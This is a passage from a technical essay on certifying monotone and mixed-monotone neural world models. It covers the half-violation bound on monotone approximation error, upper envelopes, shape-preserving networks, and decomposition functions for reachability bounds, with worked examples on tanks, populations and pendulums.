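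Checking a learned world model for monotonicity after training is not yet feasible. A latent state of 1,000 numbers would require a million sign checks, each on a much larger network than the ones with a few hundred units for which comparing two runs over a whole domain is already difficult.

### Named variables between the image and the prediction

A more practical design represents the state with named variables. Suppose an encoder estimates the levels of 20 tanks from each image, a small network predicts the next levels, and a harm function takes those predictions as input. The small network needs the same 400 sign checks however large the encoder is. The encoder acts as a sensor, so it doesn't have to be monotone. If every estimate is within 3 cm of the true level, the box extends 3 cm to either side of each estimate, and the corner argument applies to that box.

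*Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* defines what it would take for an existing latent model to have this structure. There has to be a function v that translates latent states into physical ones, such that

v(next latent state) = next physical state, starting from v(latent state).

Predicting and then translating must give the same result as translating and then predicting with the true dynamics. If this held exactly, one could translate the first state and do everything else with the physical variables. A trained model satisfies it only approximately, so the bound would have to include the errors.

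Training an encoder of this kind requires some information about the true state. *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (2024) proposes pairing each image with a distribution of plausible physical states from noisy sensors. It also argues that making the latent state discrete is not enough to give it physical meaning.

The weak point is limiting the encoder's error. Training minimizes the average squared error, but the box requires a limit that holds for every image the system might see, including images of rare and dangerous states. The list of variables may also omit something that affects the future, such as a blocked outlet. The modeller then has to treat it as an unknown disturbance and allow for its whole range.

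### What researchers have certified so far

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a monotonicity certificate for a large or latent world model. The survey by Sivaranjani and colleagues lists order-preserving networks only for systems with one input and one output. For systems with several inputs and outputs, it uses "monotone" in the inner-product sense, which does not support the corner argument. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, write that, as far as they know, nobody had previously used networks built to be monotone for formal verification. They learn the dynamics of a system of tanks and bound the network's predictions over many steps, but their network is the difference of two monotone networks and need not be monotone itself.

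Other recent certificates for world models concern different properties. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) certifies that switching from one policy to another would improve results in every world within a given set. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) estimates individual transition probabilities from an agent's choices between two goals. One goal requires a transition to happen at most r times in a series of attempts, and the other requires it to happen more than r times. The value of r at which the agent switches goals gives the estimate. Tail sums of these estimates could test whether a finite model preserves order, but only where the sums differ by more than their errors.

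Models of heating in buildings come closer. *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* (2021) separates the effects of heating, cooling and heat loss from the rest of the dynamics. It proves that raising either the heating or the temperatures outside the modelled room at any earlier time raises the predicted temperature. But the corner argument also requires the prediction to rise with the room's own starting temperature, which the proof does not cover. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022) extends the approach to several rooms and checks the signs of more than two million computed slopes for most of the models it compares, but a test on sampled points does not prove that the signs are correct everywhere.

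Alavi and colleagues studied the largest systems in this literature. They certified the safety of a controller for a power-grid model with 13,659 state variables, using 13,666 simulator queries and about 13 minutes of computation. However, their method assumes that the simulator is monotone, which queries can disprove but can't prove. Monotonicity is easier to certify for a learned network, because a solver has access to all of its weights.

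The largest learned transition function designed to preserve order appears to be the 21-variable chemical model of Wang and colleagues. It has not been certified monotone because some of its batch normalization factors may be negative. These factors are fixed after training, so a program could read them from the saved network in well under a second. The network would be monotone if all of them were positive, but if any were negative, the version that takes only the latest state as input would need 441 sign checks.

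## How much accuracy is lost when the true dynamics are not monotone

If a real system violates the order, every monotone model of it is wrong somewhere. The smallest worst-case error a monotone model can achieve is exactly half the size of the largest order violation. A trained network can have a larger error because its design may exclude some monotone functions or because training may settle on a poor one. The remedy depends on the cause, since more training, for example, cannot reduce an error that comes from the constraint itself.

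### Half the largest violation

Suppose that x ≤ y but f(x) exceeds f(y) by v. A monotone model g has g(x) ≤ g(y), so

(f(x) − g(x)) + (g(y) − f(y)) = v + (g(y) − g(x)) ≥ v.

The first bracket is how far g is too low at x, and the second is how far it is too high at y. They add up to at least v, so at least one of them is v/2 or more. A single violating pair therefore means that every monotone model, whatever its size or design, has an error of at least v/2 at x or y.

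The function halfway between the two monotone envelopes, which a solver can compute for a trained network, reaches this floor. Write U(x) for the upper envelope, the highest value of f at or below x, and L(x) for the lower one, the lowest value at or above x. Their average is monotone, and because f lies between them, it differs from f(x) by at most half the gap between U(x) and L(x). Let z be the state where f takes the value U(x), and w the state where it takes the value L(x). Then z ≤ x ≤ w, and the gap is f(z) − f(w). Since z ≤ w, the gap cannot exceed the largest order violation, V, so the average is never wrong by more than V/2. (If f is bounded but never quite reaches its highest or lowest value, states that come close enough give the same result.)

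The float switch on tank 1 reverses the order of two levels just below and just above 55 cm, so the level that starts higher ends up almost 25 cm below the other. Every monotone model of that tank is therefore wrong by at least about half that gap, or 12.5 cm, for one of the two starting levels.

This result comes from a branch of approximation theory where monotone functions are called "isotone". V. A. Ubhaya derived it for functions of one variable in *Isotone optimization. I* (1974). *Box-constrained monotone L∞-approximations to Lipschitz regularizations, with applications to robust testing* (2019) proves a version for decreasing functions on an interval. The argument does not depend on the number of variables, and Stout's *Weighted L∞ isotonic regression* (2018) gives the result for any finite partially ordered set. For a transition function with several outputs, the result applies to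 each output separately.

An engineer may care more about errors at some states than at others. Sahab (1989), in *Bounded Measurable Simultaneous Monotone Approximation*, states Ubhaya's formula with a weight w for each state. The smallest possible weighted error is the largest value of

w(x) w(y) / (w(x) + w(y)) × (f(x) − f(y))

over all pairs x ≤ y. With equal weights of 1 this is half the largest violation. If the violation is 1 and errors at y count three times as much as errors at x, the best compromise is wrong by 0.75 at x and 0.25 at y. Weights can therefore move the error away from the states that matter most, but the two errors still add up to the full violation.

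### Two worked examples

Let x be an animal population as a share of the most that its habitat can hold, and let next year's share be 3x(1 − x), so that a small population grows and a crowded one starves. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.75 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. The largest violation of monotonicity is the drop of 0.75 between x = 0.5 and x = 1, so the smallest worst-case error a monotone model can have is half of that, 0.375. One such model follows the true function until it reaches 0.375 and then stays flat, which makes it 0.375 too low at x = 0.5 and 0.375 too high at x = 1.

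The loss depends on the domain. The function only rises between 0 and 0.5, so a monotone model loses nothing there. If the domain extends to 0.6, the function falls from 0.75 to 0.72 after its peak, so the largest violation is 0.03 and the loss is 0.015. However, neither domain is forward-invariant, because a population of 0.5 moves to 0.75, outside both. A monotone model on the smaller domain is exact for one step, but the corner argument may not apply to the next. If the population grew more slowly, with 2x(1 − x) in place of 3x(1 − x), a population of 0.5 would stay at 0.5. Runs that started between 0 and 0.5 would then stay in that range, and the monotone model would be exact for any number of steps.

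The second example is the hat function, 1 − |x − 1| for x between 0 and 2. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then falls back to 0 at x = 2, like the harm from a chemical that does the most damage at a middle dose. The largest violation is 1, so the smallest worst-case error a monotone model can achieve is 0.5.

In both examples the violation covers the function's whole range, from its highest value to its lowest, so the best monotone model has the same worst-case error as the best constant model. For the hat function, always predicting 0.5 gives a worst-case error of 0.5, and no monotone model does better.

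### Worst error and average error

Training usually minimizes the average squared error, which leads to a different monotone function. *Approximation, characterization, and continuity of multivariate monotonic regression functions* (2020) proves that exactly one monotone function is closest to a given function in this sense, apart from differences on sets too small to affect the average. If the true function is 3x(1 − x) and all values of x between 0 and 1 are equally common, the closest monotone function follows it up to x = 0.25 and then stays at 0.5625, the average of the true function over the rest of the range.

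The table compares several monotone models of 3x(1 − x). The last column is the square root of the average squared error.

| Monotone model | Worst error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.26 |
| Average of the two envelopes | 0.375 | 0.27 |
| Follows the function, then flat at 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.24 |
| Least squares: follows the function, then flat at 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.18 |
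| Upper envelope: follows the function, then flat at 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

The first three models tie on worst error because it measures only the largest error. *Strict L∞ Isotonic Regression* (Stout, 2012) gives a simple case. If the values at three rising states are 3, 1 and 2, the average of the envelopes is 2, 2 and 2.5. This has an unnecessary error of 0.5 at the third state, since 2, 2 and 2 is also monotone. Stout picks a single best answer by minimizing the average of the errors raised to a power p and letting p grow without limit. This answer has the smallest possible worst error and as few large errors as possible.

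A least-squares fit depends on where the data lie. If most of the population records come from near x = 0.5, the flat part rises towards 0.75, and so does the error at x = 1. The fit concentrates its errors on rare states, which for a safety model may be the dangerous ones. But the fit always stays between the two envelopes, because moving any value outside them to the nearer envelope would keep the function monotone and reduce the squared error. So if the records cover the whole domain, the worst error of a perfectly trained monotone model is between half the largest violation and the full violation.

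### The upper envelope is enough for a bound

A model that balances errors in both directions is too low at some states, so it cannot give a bound on harm. The upper envelope can, without any help from the lower one. It is monotone, and it is never below f. If x ≤ z, then

f(x) ≤ U(x) ≤ U(z),

so a run of U from the upper corner of a box stays at or above every run of the true system from inside the box, by the same induction as in the corner argument. The lower envelope would matter only if low states were harmful or if runs could leave the domain at the bottom.

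The float switch shows the difference. For levels up to 100 cm, the upper envelope treats tank 1 as if its level stopped mattering to its own next level above 55 cm:

next x₁ ≤ 0.5 × min(x₁, 55) + 0.3 x₂ + 20.

The table gives the harm after two minutes according to each method for the original sensor report, which is the box from (40, 20) to (60, 30).

| Method | Harm after two minutes |
|---|---|
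| True worst case in the box | 2.7 |
| True dynamics from the upper corner | 0 |
| Average of the envelopes from the upper corner | 0.1 |
| Upper envelope from the upper corner | 3.45 |

Only the last method gives a valid bound. The average of the envelopes has the smallest worst-case error of any monotone model, but it predicts almost no harm.

The upper envelope is never below f, but it can be too high by as much as the largest violation V, which is twice the worst error of the best monotone fit. Every monotone upper bound has an error at least this large somewhere. If x ≤ y and f(x) exceeds f(y) by V, a monotone g that is never below f has g(y) ≥ g(x) ≥ f(x) = f(y) + V. The bound for a particular box may be much tighter, because the envelope loses accuracy only when the states that cause the violation lie below the box. For the hat function, the upper envelope gives 1 for both the box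 from 0.5 to 2 and the box from 1.5 to 2. The true maximum is also 1 in the first box, so no accuracy is lost there, but it is 0.5 in the second.

Over many steps, the excess can stay small or grow until the bound is useless. For the animal population, the run of the upper envelope settles at 0.75, while almost every real run approaches two thirds. The bound is much looser for an epidemic that leaves lasting immunity. In the earlier example, the day's new infections are S × I and half of the infectious people recover. Infections reduce the number of susceptible people, but the upper envelope must also cover a lower state with no infections, so its susceptible share never falls. If that share is 90%, the bound on infections grows by 40% a day. Starting from 10%, it reaches 38% on day 4, when the true figure is 23%, and by day 7 it exceeds the whole population.

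The one-day error is modest by comparison. With up to 90% of the population susceptible and up to 25% infectious, the largest violation is 22.5 percentage points, so the best monotone model of one day is off by at most about 11 points. A small one-step error therefore does not guarantee that a monotone model will give a useful bound a week ahead.

### Monotone functions that a design leaves out

A monotone network can lose accuracy even when the true function is monotone. For example, a ReLU network with non-negative weights fitted to √x between 0 and 1 has an error of at least 1/8 somewhere in that range. The half-violation rule does not include this loss, because it compares f with every monotone function, including those that a given network design cannot represent.

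Suau, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Shape-Preserving Networks*, present a design with a limit of this kind. Their network adds up functions of one variable and functions of two variables. To make a one-variable function rise, they integrate a positive slope, as Wehenkel and Louppe do. To fix the curvature as well, they build the slope from a second integral:

U(x) = b₀ + ∫₀ˣ σ( b₁ ± ∫₀ᵗ σ(g(s)) ds ) dt.

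Here U is one of these functions rather than an envelope, g is an ordinary neural network, and σ is an increasing function whose output is always positive. A plus sign makes the slope increase, so the curve is convex, while a minus sign makes the slope decrease, so the curve is concave. The outer σ keeps the slope positive in both cases, so a designer who knows that an effect rises but levels off can build both facts into the model.

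The program approximates each integral with a running total over a fixed grid of 50 to 100 points and joins the totals with straight lines. Each amount added is positive, so the computed function also increases. This avoids a problem with Wehenkel and Louppe's network, where only the exact integral is guaranteed to be monotone.

The two-variable functions can still fall. At each grid step of one variable, the program finds the largest fall across all values of the other variable and adds that amount back from that step onward. This restores the order, but the faster of the two versions can add more than necessary, which can also reduce accuracy.

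Effects that involve three or more variables at once are out of reach, as Suau and colleagues acknowledge. The harm that occurs when at least two of three tanks are high shows how much this can cost. For any sum of functions of one or two variables, the following total is zero: the value with all three tanks high, minus the three values with two high, plus the three values with one high, minus the value with none high. For the true harm, the total is 1 − 3 + 0 − 0 = −2. The total contains eight values, so if the model is wrong by at most e at each, the two totals differ by at most 8e. So e is at least 0.25. The formula

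0.5 × (number of high tanks) − 0.25

reaches this limit, with values of −0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25. The best model of this kind is therefore wrong by a quarter of the full range on a function with no order violation at all.

If the constraints are true and the network can represent the function, the loss of accuracy can be negligible. Suau and colleagues tested networks on five known functions, training them on 1,000 noisy points from the middle of the domain. Within that region, the constrained network and an ordinary one had similar errors, mostly about the size of the noise. Outside it, the constrained network did better on all five functions. For an S-shaped curve, its mean squared error there was 0.003, compared with 0.045 for the ordinary network.

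Sivaranjani and colleagues expect a model with the right physical constraint to fit the training data slightly less well but new data better. The clearest example in the experiment is a bowl-shaped function, for which the constraint was convexity, not monotonicity. The ordinary network fitted some of the noise, so it had a lower error than the constrained network on the training points (0.0017 against 0.0025) but a higher error on new points from the same region (0.0032 against 0.0023).

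### A supercomputer's chillers and a pendulum

Few experiments seem to have imposed monotonicity on dynamics known to violate it. The closest measured loss of accuracy is in malware detectors, where the constraint discards real evidence that a program is harmless. For physical systems, the best example is a set of records that violates the order only briefly.

Suau and colleagues predicted the chiller power of Marconi100, a supercomputer at the Italian computing centre CINECA, from the outside temperature and the computers' power use. They had about 690,000 records taken a minute apart. Physically, chiller power should rise with both inputs. But on 14 August 2021 a chiller plant shut down for almost four hours, and chiller power fell from about 560 to 305 kW on a day when the temperature exceeded 35 °C.

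| Model | Mean squared test error | Slices with a violation in temperature | Slices with a violation in computer power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape-preserving network | 1,247 | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary network | 1,209 | 14% | 21% |

A slice here is a series of predictions in which one input rises and the other stays fixed. The constraint raised the mean squared error by 3%, which is hardly noticeable because both models had a typical error of about 35 kW. Suau and colleagues attribute the difference to the shutdown, which the ordinary network fitted and the constrained one could not. A rough calculation suggests that the shutdown explains only part of it. A model that predicted 560 kW throughout the 221-minute shutdown would have a squared error of about 65,000 per minute. Averaged over all the records, that adds 21 to the mean squared error, a little over half of the gap of 38. The rest may come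 from the design, the training or real reversals in the data with some other cause.

As with the pneumonia patients who had asthma, the right model depends on the question. A model that has learned from a breakdown that hot days need less power is the wrong one for estimating how much the chillers require on a hot day. But for forecasting actual power use, breakdowns included, the monotone model loses a little accuracy. The percentages of slices do not measure how serious the ordinary network's violations were, because a tiny reversal counts the same as a large one.

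The same researchers also built a world model of a pendulum that a motor can swing upright. The state is the pendulum's angle from upright and its speed of rotation. The model adds two learned effects to the current speed. The motor's effect always rises with its torque. Gravity's effect is a concave function of the angle and is zero when the pendulum is upright and when it hangs straight down.

The pendulum model is monotone in the torque but not in the state. Within 90 degrees of upright, leaning further makes the pendulum fall faster, so the dynamics preserve order. Below the horizontal, the effect of gravity shrinks as the angle grows, so a larger angle can lead to a lower speed. If G is the most that gravity can change the speed in one step, the largest violation over the full range of angles is G, and a model forced to be monotone in the angle would be wrong by at least G/2 somewhere.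 Suau and colleagues avoid this error by requiring monotonicity only in the torque, but the corner argument then works only near the upright position.

The shape-preserving model's squared error after one step was about an eighth of an ordinary network's. A planner that used it to choose actions scored −403.1, almost the same as with the true dynamics (−402.8), while a planner with the ordinary network scored −682.5. These figures do not measure the benefit of monotonicity alone, because the shape-preserving model also started with the separation of gravity from torque, the symmetry between left and right, and the angles at which gravity has no effect. The ordinary network had to learn all of this from random swings that began at the bottom.

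### When training is the obstacle

*Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* gives the fullest measurements of accuracy over long runs. It is the published version of Wang, Gao and Pajic's 2020 study of cooperating populations and chemical reactions. They trained ordinary networks, monotone networks, and monotone networks with a stability constraint.

To impose stability, they trained a second network to act as a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure that is zero at the system's resting point and falls at every step. Training penalized the first network whenever its predicted state failed to lower this measure. Each table cell gives the error after 1,500, 2,500 and 3,500 steps, as a percentage of the size of the true state.

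| System and input | Ordinary | Monotone | Monotone and stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations, latest state | 57, 103, 141 | 51, 94, 130 | 5, 9, 10 |
| Populations, last 100 states | 16, 16, 20 | 12, 13, 16 | 11, 11, 11 |
| Chemicals, latest state | 160, 193, 224 | 27, 45, 63 | 22, 39, 55 |
| Chemicals, last 100 states | 4, 3, 4 | 4, 9, 17 | 4, 3, 3 |

The monotone constraint reduced the error in the first three rows, but only the third shows a large effect. For populations predicted from the latest state, it reduced the error from 141% to 130%, which is still too high to be useful. Only the stability constraint made those predictions usable. In the last row, the monotone constraint increased the error, and the increase grew with time. Wang and colleagues write that either constraint reduces the errors, but this row of their results is an exception.

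Wang and colleagues chose both systems for being monotone, so a false constraint is unlikely to explain the lost accuracy. However, in their printed equation for the first chemical, its next value falls as the second chemical rises, which would violate the order. This may be a misprint, since a loss term would normally depend on the first chemical's own level. If the simulator used the equation as printed, part of the lost accuracy comes from the constraint.

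The last column of the table suggests that the problem was in training. When the stability constraint was added to the monotone one, the error after 3,500 steps fell from 17% to 3%. So a monotone network of this design could predict the chemicals well, but training with the monotone constraint alone did not find it. Resetting the negative weights after each update can undo part of that update's improvement. The table doesn't give the spread across repeated training runs, so chance may also have contributed to the difference.

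The monotone networks also contain the batch normalization that allows occasional order violations. Wang and colleagues call these violations minor but do not report their size. They checked for violations by plotting each variable's next value against its present value over the first 250 steps of a predicted run. Such a plot cannot establish that a network preserves order, because the other variables also change during the run. The errors in the table therefore come from networks with a softened constraint, and a strict constraint might have produced larger errors.

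### Estimating the loss in advance

Before imposing a monotone constraint, a modeller can use the records to get a first estimate of how much accuracy it will lose. The smallest worst-case error that any monotone model can have on those records is half the largest order violation among them, and Stout shows that a program can quickly compute a fit that achieves it. If a monotone network's worst training error is far above this figure, the excess is not due to the constraint, and a more flexible design or better training may help. If the two are close, only a weaker constraint or a smaller domain will help. However, some of the violations may be noise. If two instrument readings are out of order by 0.3 cm only because of measurement errors, a monotone model that misses both by 0.15 cm may be closer to the truth than a model that fits them exactly.

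With many variables, the records provide little information about the loss of accuracy, because hardly any pairs of them are comparable. If 20 variables vary independently, the chance that one of two random states is at or below the other in every coordinate is about two in a million. A thousand records form almost 500,000 pairs, of which about one would be comparable. A monotone function could then fit nearly all the records perfectly even if the true dynamics had large violations of monotonicity. Variables in a physical system tend to rise and fall together, which makes more pairs comparable, but the estimated loss of accuracy can still be far too low.

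A better method is to train an ordinary network first and have a solver find its largest violation. If the network is never wrong by more than δ, the true system's largest violation is within 2δ of the network's, because each violation compares two values. The unavoidable loss is half the true system's largest violation, so it is within δ of half the network's. If the network has a violation of 25 cm and is accurate to 1 cm, a monotone model will be wrong by at least 11.5 cm somewhere, and the float switch or something like it is real. If the violation is 0.3 cm and the network is accurate only to 0.5 cm, the true system may have no violation, and the constraint may lose no accuracy.

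## Splitting a model into rising and falling parts

If the violations are real, a modeller can keep the model unchanged and use a different method to bound its output. A rise in the state can increase an output through some effects and decrease it through others. The method separates the increasing effects from the decreasing ones and evaluates them at opposite corners of the box. The model keeps its accuracy, but the bound is usually looser.

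A decomposition function for f is a function d(x, y) of two states that never falls as x rises, never rises as y rises, and equals f(x) when y = x. A function that has one is mixed-monotone. For any state x in the box from a to b,

d(a, b) ≤ d(x, x) = f(x) ≤ d(b, a).

The upper bound holds because raising the first argument of d(x, x) from x to b and lowering the second from x to a cannot lower d. The lower bound works the same way. Coogan and Arcak, in *Efficient Finite Abstraction of Mixed Monotone Systems*, prove this for any number of variables and for disturbances, which enter d twice, as the state does. If f is monotone, d(x, y) = f(x) works, and the upper bound reduces to the corner argument.

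For the controller that removes 1.5 times the excess x at every step, the next excess is −0.5x, so d(x, y) = −0.5y. If the excess is between 2 and 4, the upper bound is d(4, 2) = −1, which is the true maximum. The corner argument gives −2, which is too low to be a valid upper bound.

### A monotone system of twice the size

To bound several steps, the modeller moves both corners forward together:

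next a = d(a, b)

next b = d(b, a).

For a model with n state variables, this system has 2n variables. Coogan calls it the embedding system. We rank one pair of corners above another when its lower corner is higher and its upper corner is lower, so the higher-ranked pair is a smaller box inside the other. The embedding system is monotone under this ranking, which means that nested boxes stay nested. A single state x is the pair (x, x), a box of zero size, and from there the embedding system follows f. If x starts inside the sensor box, it therefore stays inside the moving box, so one run of the embedding system bounds every run of the original that starts in the sensor box.

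The two-corner test for a forward-invariant domain also works for a split model. Coogan proves that if the first step leads to a box inside the starting box, no run leaves the starting box, and all runs from it approach a limiting box. Suppose a disturbance w between −1 and 1 acts on the controller above, so next x = −0.5x + w. The box from −4 to 4 leads to the box from −3 to 3, then −2.5 to 2.5, and the limit is −2 to 2. No smaller limit is possible here, because x = −2 and w = 1 give a next x of 2.

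The harm function needs a decomposition function too, unless it is monotone. For temperature, one choice is the larger of the harm from heat at x and the harm from cold at y. Over a range of temperatures, this function gives the harm at the worse end, so it is equivalent to the rule of checking both ends.

### Finding a decomposition function

The easiest case is a Jacobian whose entries never change sign. Coogan and Arcak take each variable from x if it raises the output and from y if it lowers it. The resulting bound on each output is exact for one step, because some state in the box has exactly that mixture of high and low coordinates. The sign-cycle test no longer matters, so the epidemic with lasting immunity qualifies. If S and I are the susceptible and infectious shares and a prime marks a value from the second state, the daily model becomes

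next S = S(1 − I′)

next I = I(0.5 + S).

If the slope changes sign, a limit on its size is enough. When the slope of a one-variable function f never exceeds a positive number M, one decomposition function is

d(x, y) = f(y) + M(x − y).

If the slope of f never exceeds a positive number M, then g(x, y) = f(y) + M(x − y) is a decomposition function for f. It rises in x at the rate M, and it never rises in y because its slope there is the slope of f minus M. *On sufficient conditions for mixed monotonicity* (2018) constructs decomposition functions from bounds on the derivatives. Such bounds exist for every function with continuous derivatives on a closed and bounded domain.

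*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* proves a similar result for smooth functions on a box by splitting them into a rising part plus a falling part. The proof rescales the inputs to lie between 0 and 1, where every power of an input rises, then expands the function as a polynomial plus a remainder. It puts terms with positive coefficients in the rising part and terms with negative coefficients in the falling part, and splits the remainder separately. For the population model 3x(1 − x), the parts are 3x and −3x². Bounding each part separately for x between 0 and 1 gives a range from −3 to 3, although the model's true values lie between 0 and 0.75.

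At the other extreme, Coogan shows that every continuous transition function f has a tightest decomposition function. When x ≤ y it takes the lowest value of f in the box between them, and when y ≤ x it takes the highest. This is exact for one step but rarely useful. *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances* (2020) points out that evaluating it means computing a reachable set, which was the original problem. Alavi and colleagues argue that assuming monotonicity loses little generality, since any system embeds in a larger monotone one. Such an embedding always exists, but it helps only if it is easy to evaluate and reasonably tight.

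### Why some splits are looser than others

Writing f as the difference of two monotone functions, f = g − h, gives a simple decomposition function, d(x, y) = g(x) − h(y). For inputs between a and b, f lies between g(a) − h(b) and g(b) − h(a).

Fingerhut and colleagues use the hat function, 1 − |x − 1| for x between 0 and 2, to show how much the choice of g and h matters. One split is

g(x) = x and h(x) = 2 max(0, x − 1),

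which gives a bound from −2 to 2, with a width of 4. (The slope formula with M = 1 produces exactly this split.) A better one is

g(x) = min(x, 1) and h(x) = max(0, x − 1),

which gives a bound from −1 to 1, with a width of 2. The true range is from 0 to 1, with a width of 1. In the looser split, g rises by 1 and h by 2 as x goes from 1 to 2. One unit of each cancels in f, but both add to the width because the bound evaluates g and h at opposite corners.

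No difference of monotone functions can do better than 2 here. The width of the bound is

(g(b) − g(a)) + (h(b) − h(a)).

Along any rising sequence of states from a to b, each move changes f by at most the rise in g plus the rise in h. The absolute changes in f therefore sum to at most the width. The largest such sum over all rising sequences is the total variation of f, so the width is at least the total variation. The hat function rises by 1 and falls by 1, so its total variation is 2.

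Fingerhut and colleagues also prove that some split reaches this limit. If V(x) is the total variation from a to x, the split is

g(x) = (V(x) + f(x))/2 and h(x) = (V(x) − f(x))/2.

For the hat function, V(x) = x, and the formulas return the better split. With several inputs, a single split cannot always be best for both the whole box and every smaller box inside it, because a rising sequence to the smaller box's upper corner can go around its lower corner and pick up more variation.

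The theorem covers only differences of monotone functions. The function

d(x, y) = min(x, 1, 2 − y)

is also a decomposition function for the hat, and its bound is exact on every interval. Fingerhut and colleagues leave such general forms to future work.

### Training a network to have a tight split

Fingerhut and colleagues build g and h as two networks with non-negative weights and train them together. Each output has its own pair. The training objective is

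squared error + β × (width of the bound on a small box around a training input).

The second term adds little computation because the bound takes only two evaluations of the network. β increases in stages so that the network fits the data before training starts to tighten the bound.

They tested a wavy function of one variable, a pendulum, and a pair of tanks, one draining into the other, and measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for. Without the width penalty, the mean R² was within 0.011 of an unconstrained network's in every configuration, but a gap that small can still mean a large difference in error. On the wavy function with four layers, R² was 0.9895 against the unconstrained network's 0.9998, which leaves roughly 50 times as much variation unexplained. For the tanks with three layers, the scores were 0.9993 and 0.9997.

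The table compares the two-corner bound with CROWN, which bounds a network by linear relaxation, and α-CROWN, which also adjusts the relaxation to tighten the bound. All three methods bounded the same networks, trained on the wavy function without the width penalty. The middle columns give the width of the bound divided by the width of the output range found by sampling, so 1 is ideal. The last two columns give the running time as a multiple of the two-corner method's.

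| Layers | Two corners | CROWN | α-CROWN | CROWN time | α-CROWN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.07 | 1.001 | 24 | 1,490 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.12 | 1.004 | 54 | 6,130 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.002 | 112 | 8,750 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 1.002 | 193 | 12,900 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.002 | 256 | 20,600 |

The two-corner bound is much looser than CROWN's for shallow networks but tighter for deep ones. α-CROWN gives the tightest bound at every depth, but at eight layers it took about 4.3 seconds, while the two-corner bound needed only two evaluations and 0.2 milliseconds. Speed matters most for a controller that needs a new bound many times a second, whereas an engineer who needs only one bound can wait for α-CROWN.

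The penalty tightens the bound. Without it, the bound for the tanks was 1.88 times as wide as the sampled range. With β = 0.01, the two widths matched and R² fell only from 0.9999 to 0.9998, but with β = 1, R² fell to 0.86. Once the split is as good as it can be, training can shrink the bound further only by flattening the function.

The width of the bound also depends on the choice of monotone network for g and h. Fingerhut and colleagues tried the design that adds a linear term to a network with a bounded slope. On a function of two inputs, it gave a bound 19.4 times as wide as the sampled range, compared with 1.045 times with non-negative weights. The linear terms cancel in g − h, but both add to the width of the bound.

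Interval propagation, the simplest verification method, carries a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. With non-negative weights, this gives the same bound as evaluating g and h at the two corners. The contribution is therefore a network for which interval propagation gives a tight bound, and a way to train it that takes little compute. The two evaluations ran about ten times faster than a standard implementation of interval propagation, although some of the difference may be software overhead.

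Fingerhut and colleagues also followed the tanks for up to 40 steps. The two-corner bound stayed close to the sampled states. A rival method that tracks slanted shapes called zonotopes, applied to an ordinary eight-layer network, typically gave a set more than a million units wide after 11 steps. But these tanks preserve order, so an ideal model needs no falling part. The test therefore does not show how well the method works over many steps on a system that needs one. The researchers list this among their limitations, along with having tested only regression tasks. They also note that the bound applies to the network and not to the system it models.

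The network in this test predicts the next state. When it predicted the change in state instead, the eight-layer network's bound on the tanks widened from 1.08 to 1.37 times the sampled range. A fuller tank loses more water, so the change in level has a falling part even though the next level does not.

### Networks trained in the ordinary way

Most work on mixed monotonicity and neural networks starts with an already-trained network. In *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, Meyer (2021) applied mixed monotonicity to the whole network and to every partial network within it, then intersected the results. This approach works with any activation function whose slope is bounded, including smooth ones that many verifiers of the time could not handle.

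*Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) covers controllers that keep a system safe by solving an optimization problem at every moment. It trains a network to imitate the controller, bounds the network's output with tools such as CROWN, and builds those bounds into a doubled system. One run of the doubled system then bounds every run of the original system when the network controls it.

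In a neural differential equation, a network gives the rate of change of the state. In *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025) bound the network's Jacobian, use the bounds to build a doubled differential equation, and solve it once. They compare the result with two established tools, CORA and NNV, on a two-variable spiral and a five-variable system. The table gives their tightness scores, where lower is tighter, and running times relative to the doubled system. For the five-variable system, the scores cover three pairs of variables.

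| Method | Spiral, tightness | Five variables, tightness | Spiral, time | Five variables, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled system | 24.59 | 2.29, 2.30, 1.79 | 1 | 1 |
| CORA | 1.61 | 1.33, 1.11, 1.13 | 30 | 16 |
| NNV | 1.71 | 2.52, 8.74, 2.43 | 26 | 14 |

The bound on the spiral is very loose. Sayed and colleagues halved its score to 12.05 by bounding only the edges of the starting box. This is enough because the solution of a neural differential equation maps the boundary of a set to the boundary of its image. Restarting the doubled system after each short interval gave no improvement and took almost 100 times as long. Sayed and colleagues recommend the method for high-dimensional and real-time uses, but neither test had more than five variables.

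### Splits and envelopes

Monotone envelopes also give bounds over a box. The upper envelope's value at the box's upper corner is the upper bound, and the lower envelope's value at the lower corner is the lower bound. For the hat function between 0 and 2, the envelopes give the exact range, 0 to 1, while the better split gives −1 to 1. Between 1.5 and 2, the split gives the exact range, 0 to 0.5, because g is constant there and h rises from 0.5 to 1. The envelopes still give 0 to 1, because the upper envelope stays at 1 after the peak, which is below the box.

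The upper end of the split's bound is

g(b) − h(a) = f(a) + (g(b) − g(a)),

so it adds up every rise inside the box, even if a fall follows each one. If a function climbs from 0 to 1 and back five times, the best split gives an upper bound of 5 and the envelope gives 1. Envelopes are therefore better for functions that oscillate within the box, and splits are better for boxes where the function mostly falls.

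The float switch on tank 1 shows both cases. A natural split puts the ordinary tank law in the rising part and the 25 cm that the switch drains when the level is above 55 cm in the falling part. The table gives the bound on harm after two minutes when tank 2 holds between 20 and 30 cm.

| Level in tank 1 | True worst case | Upper envelope | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 cm | 2.7 | 3.45 | 4.2 |
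| 56 to 60 cm | 0 | 3.45 | 0 |

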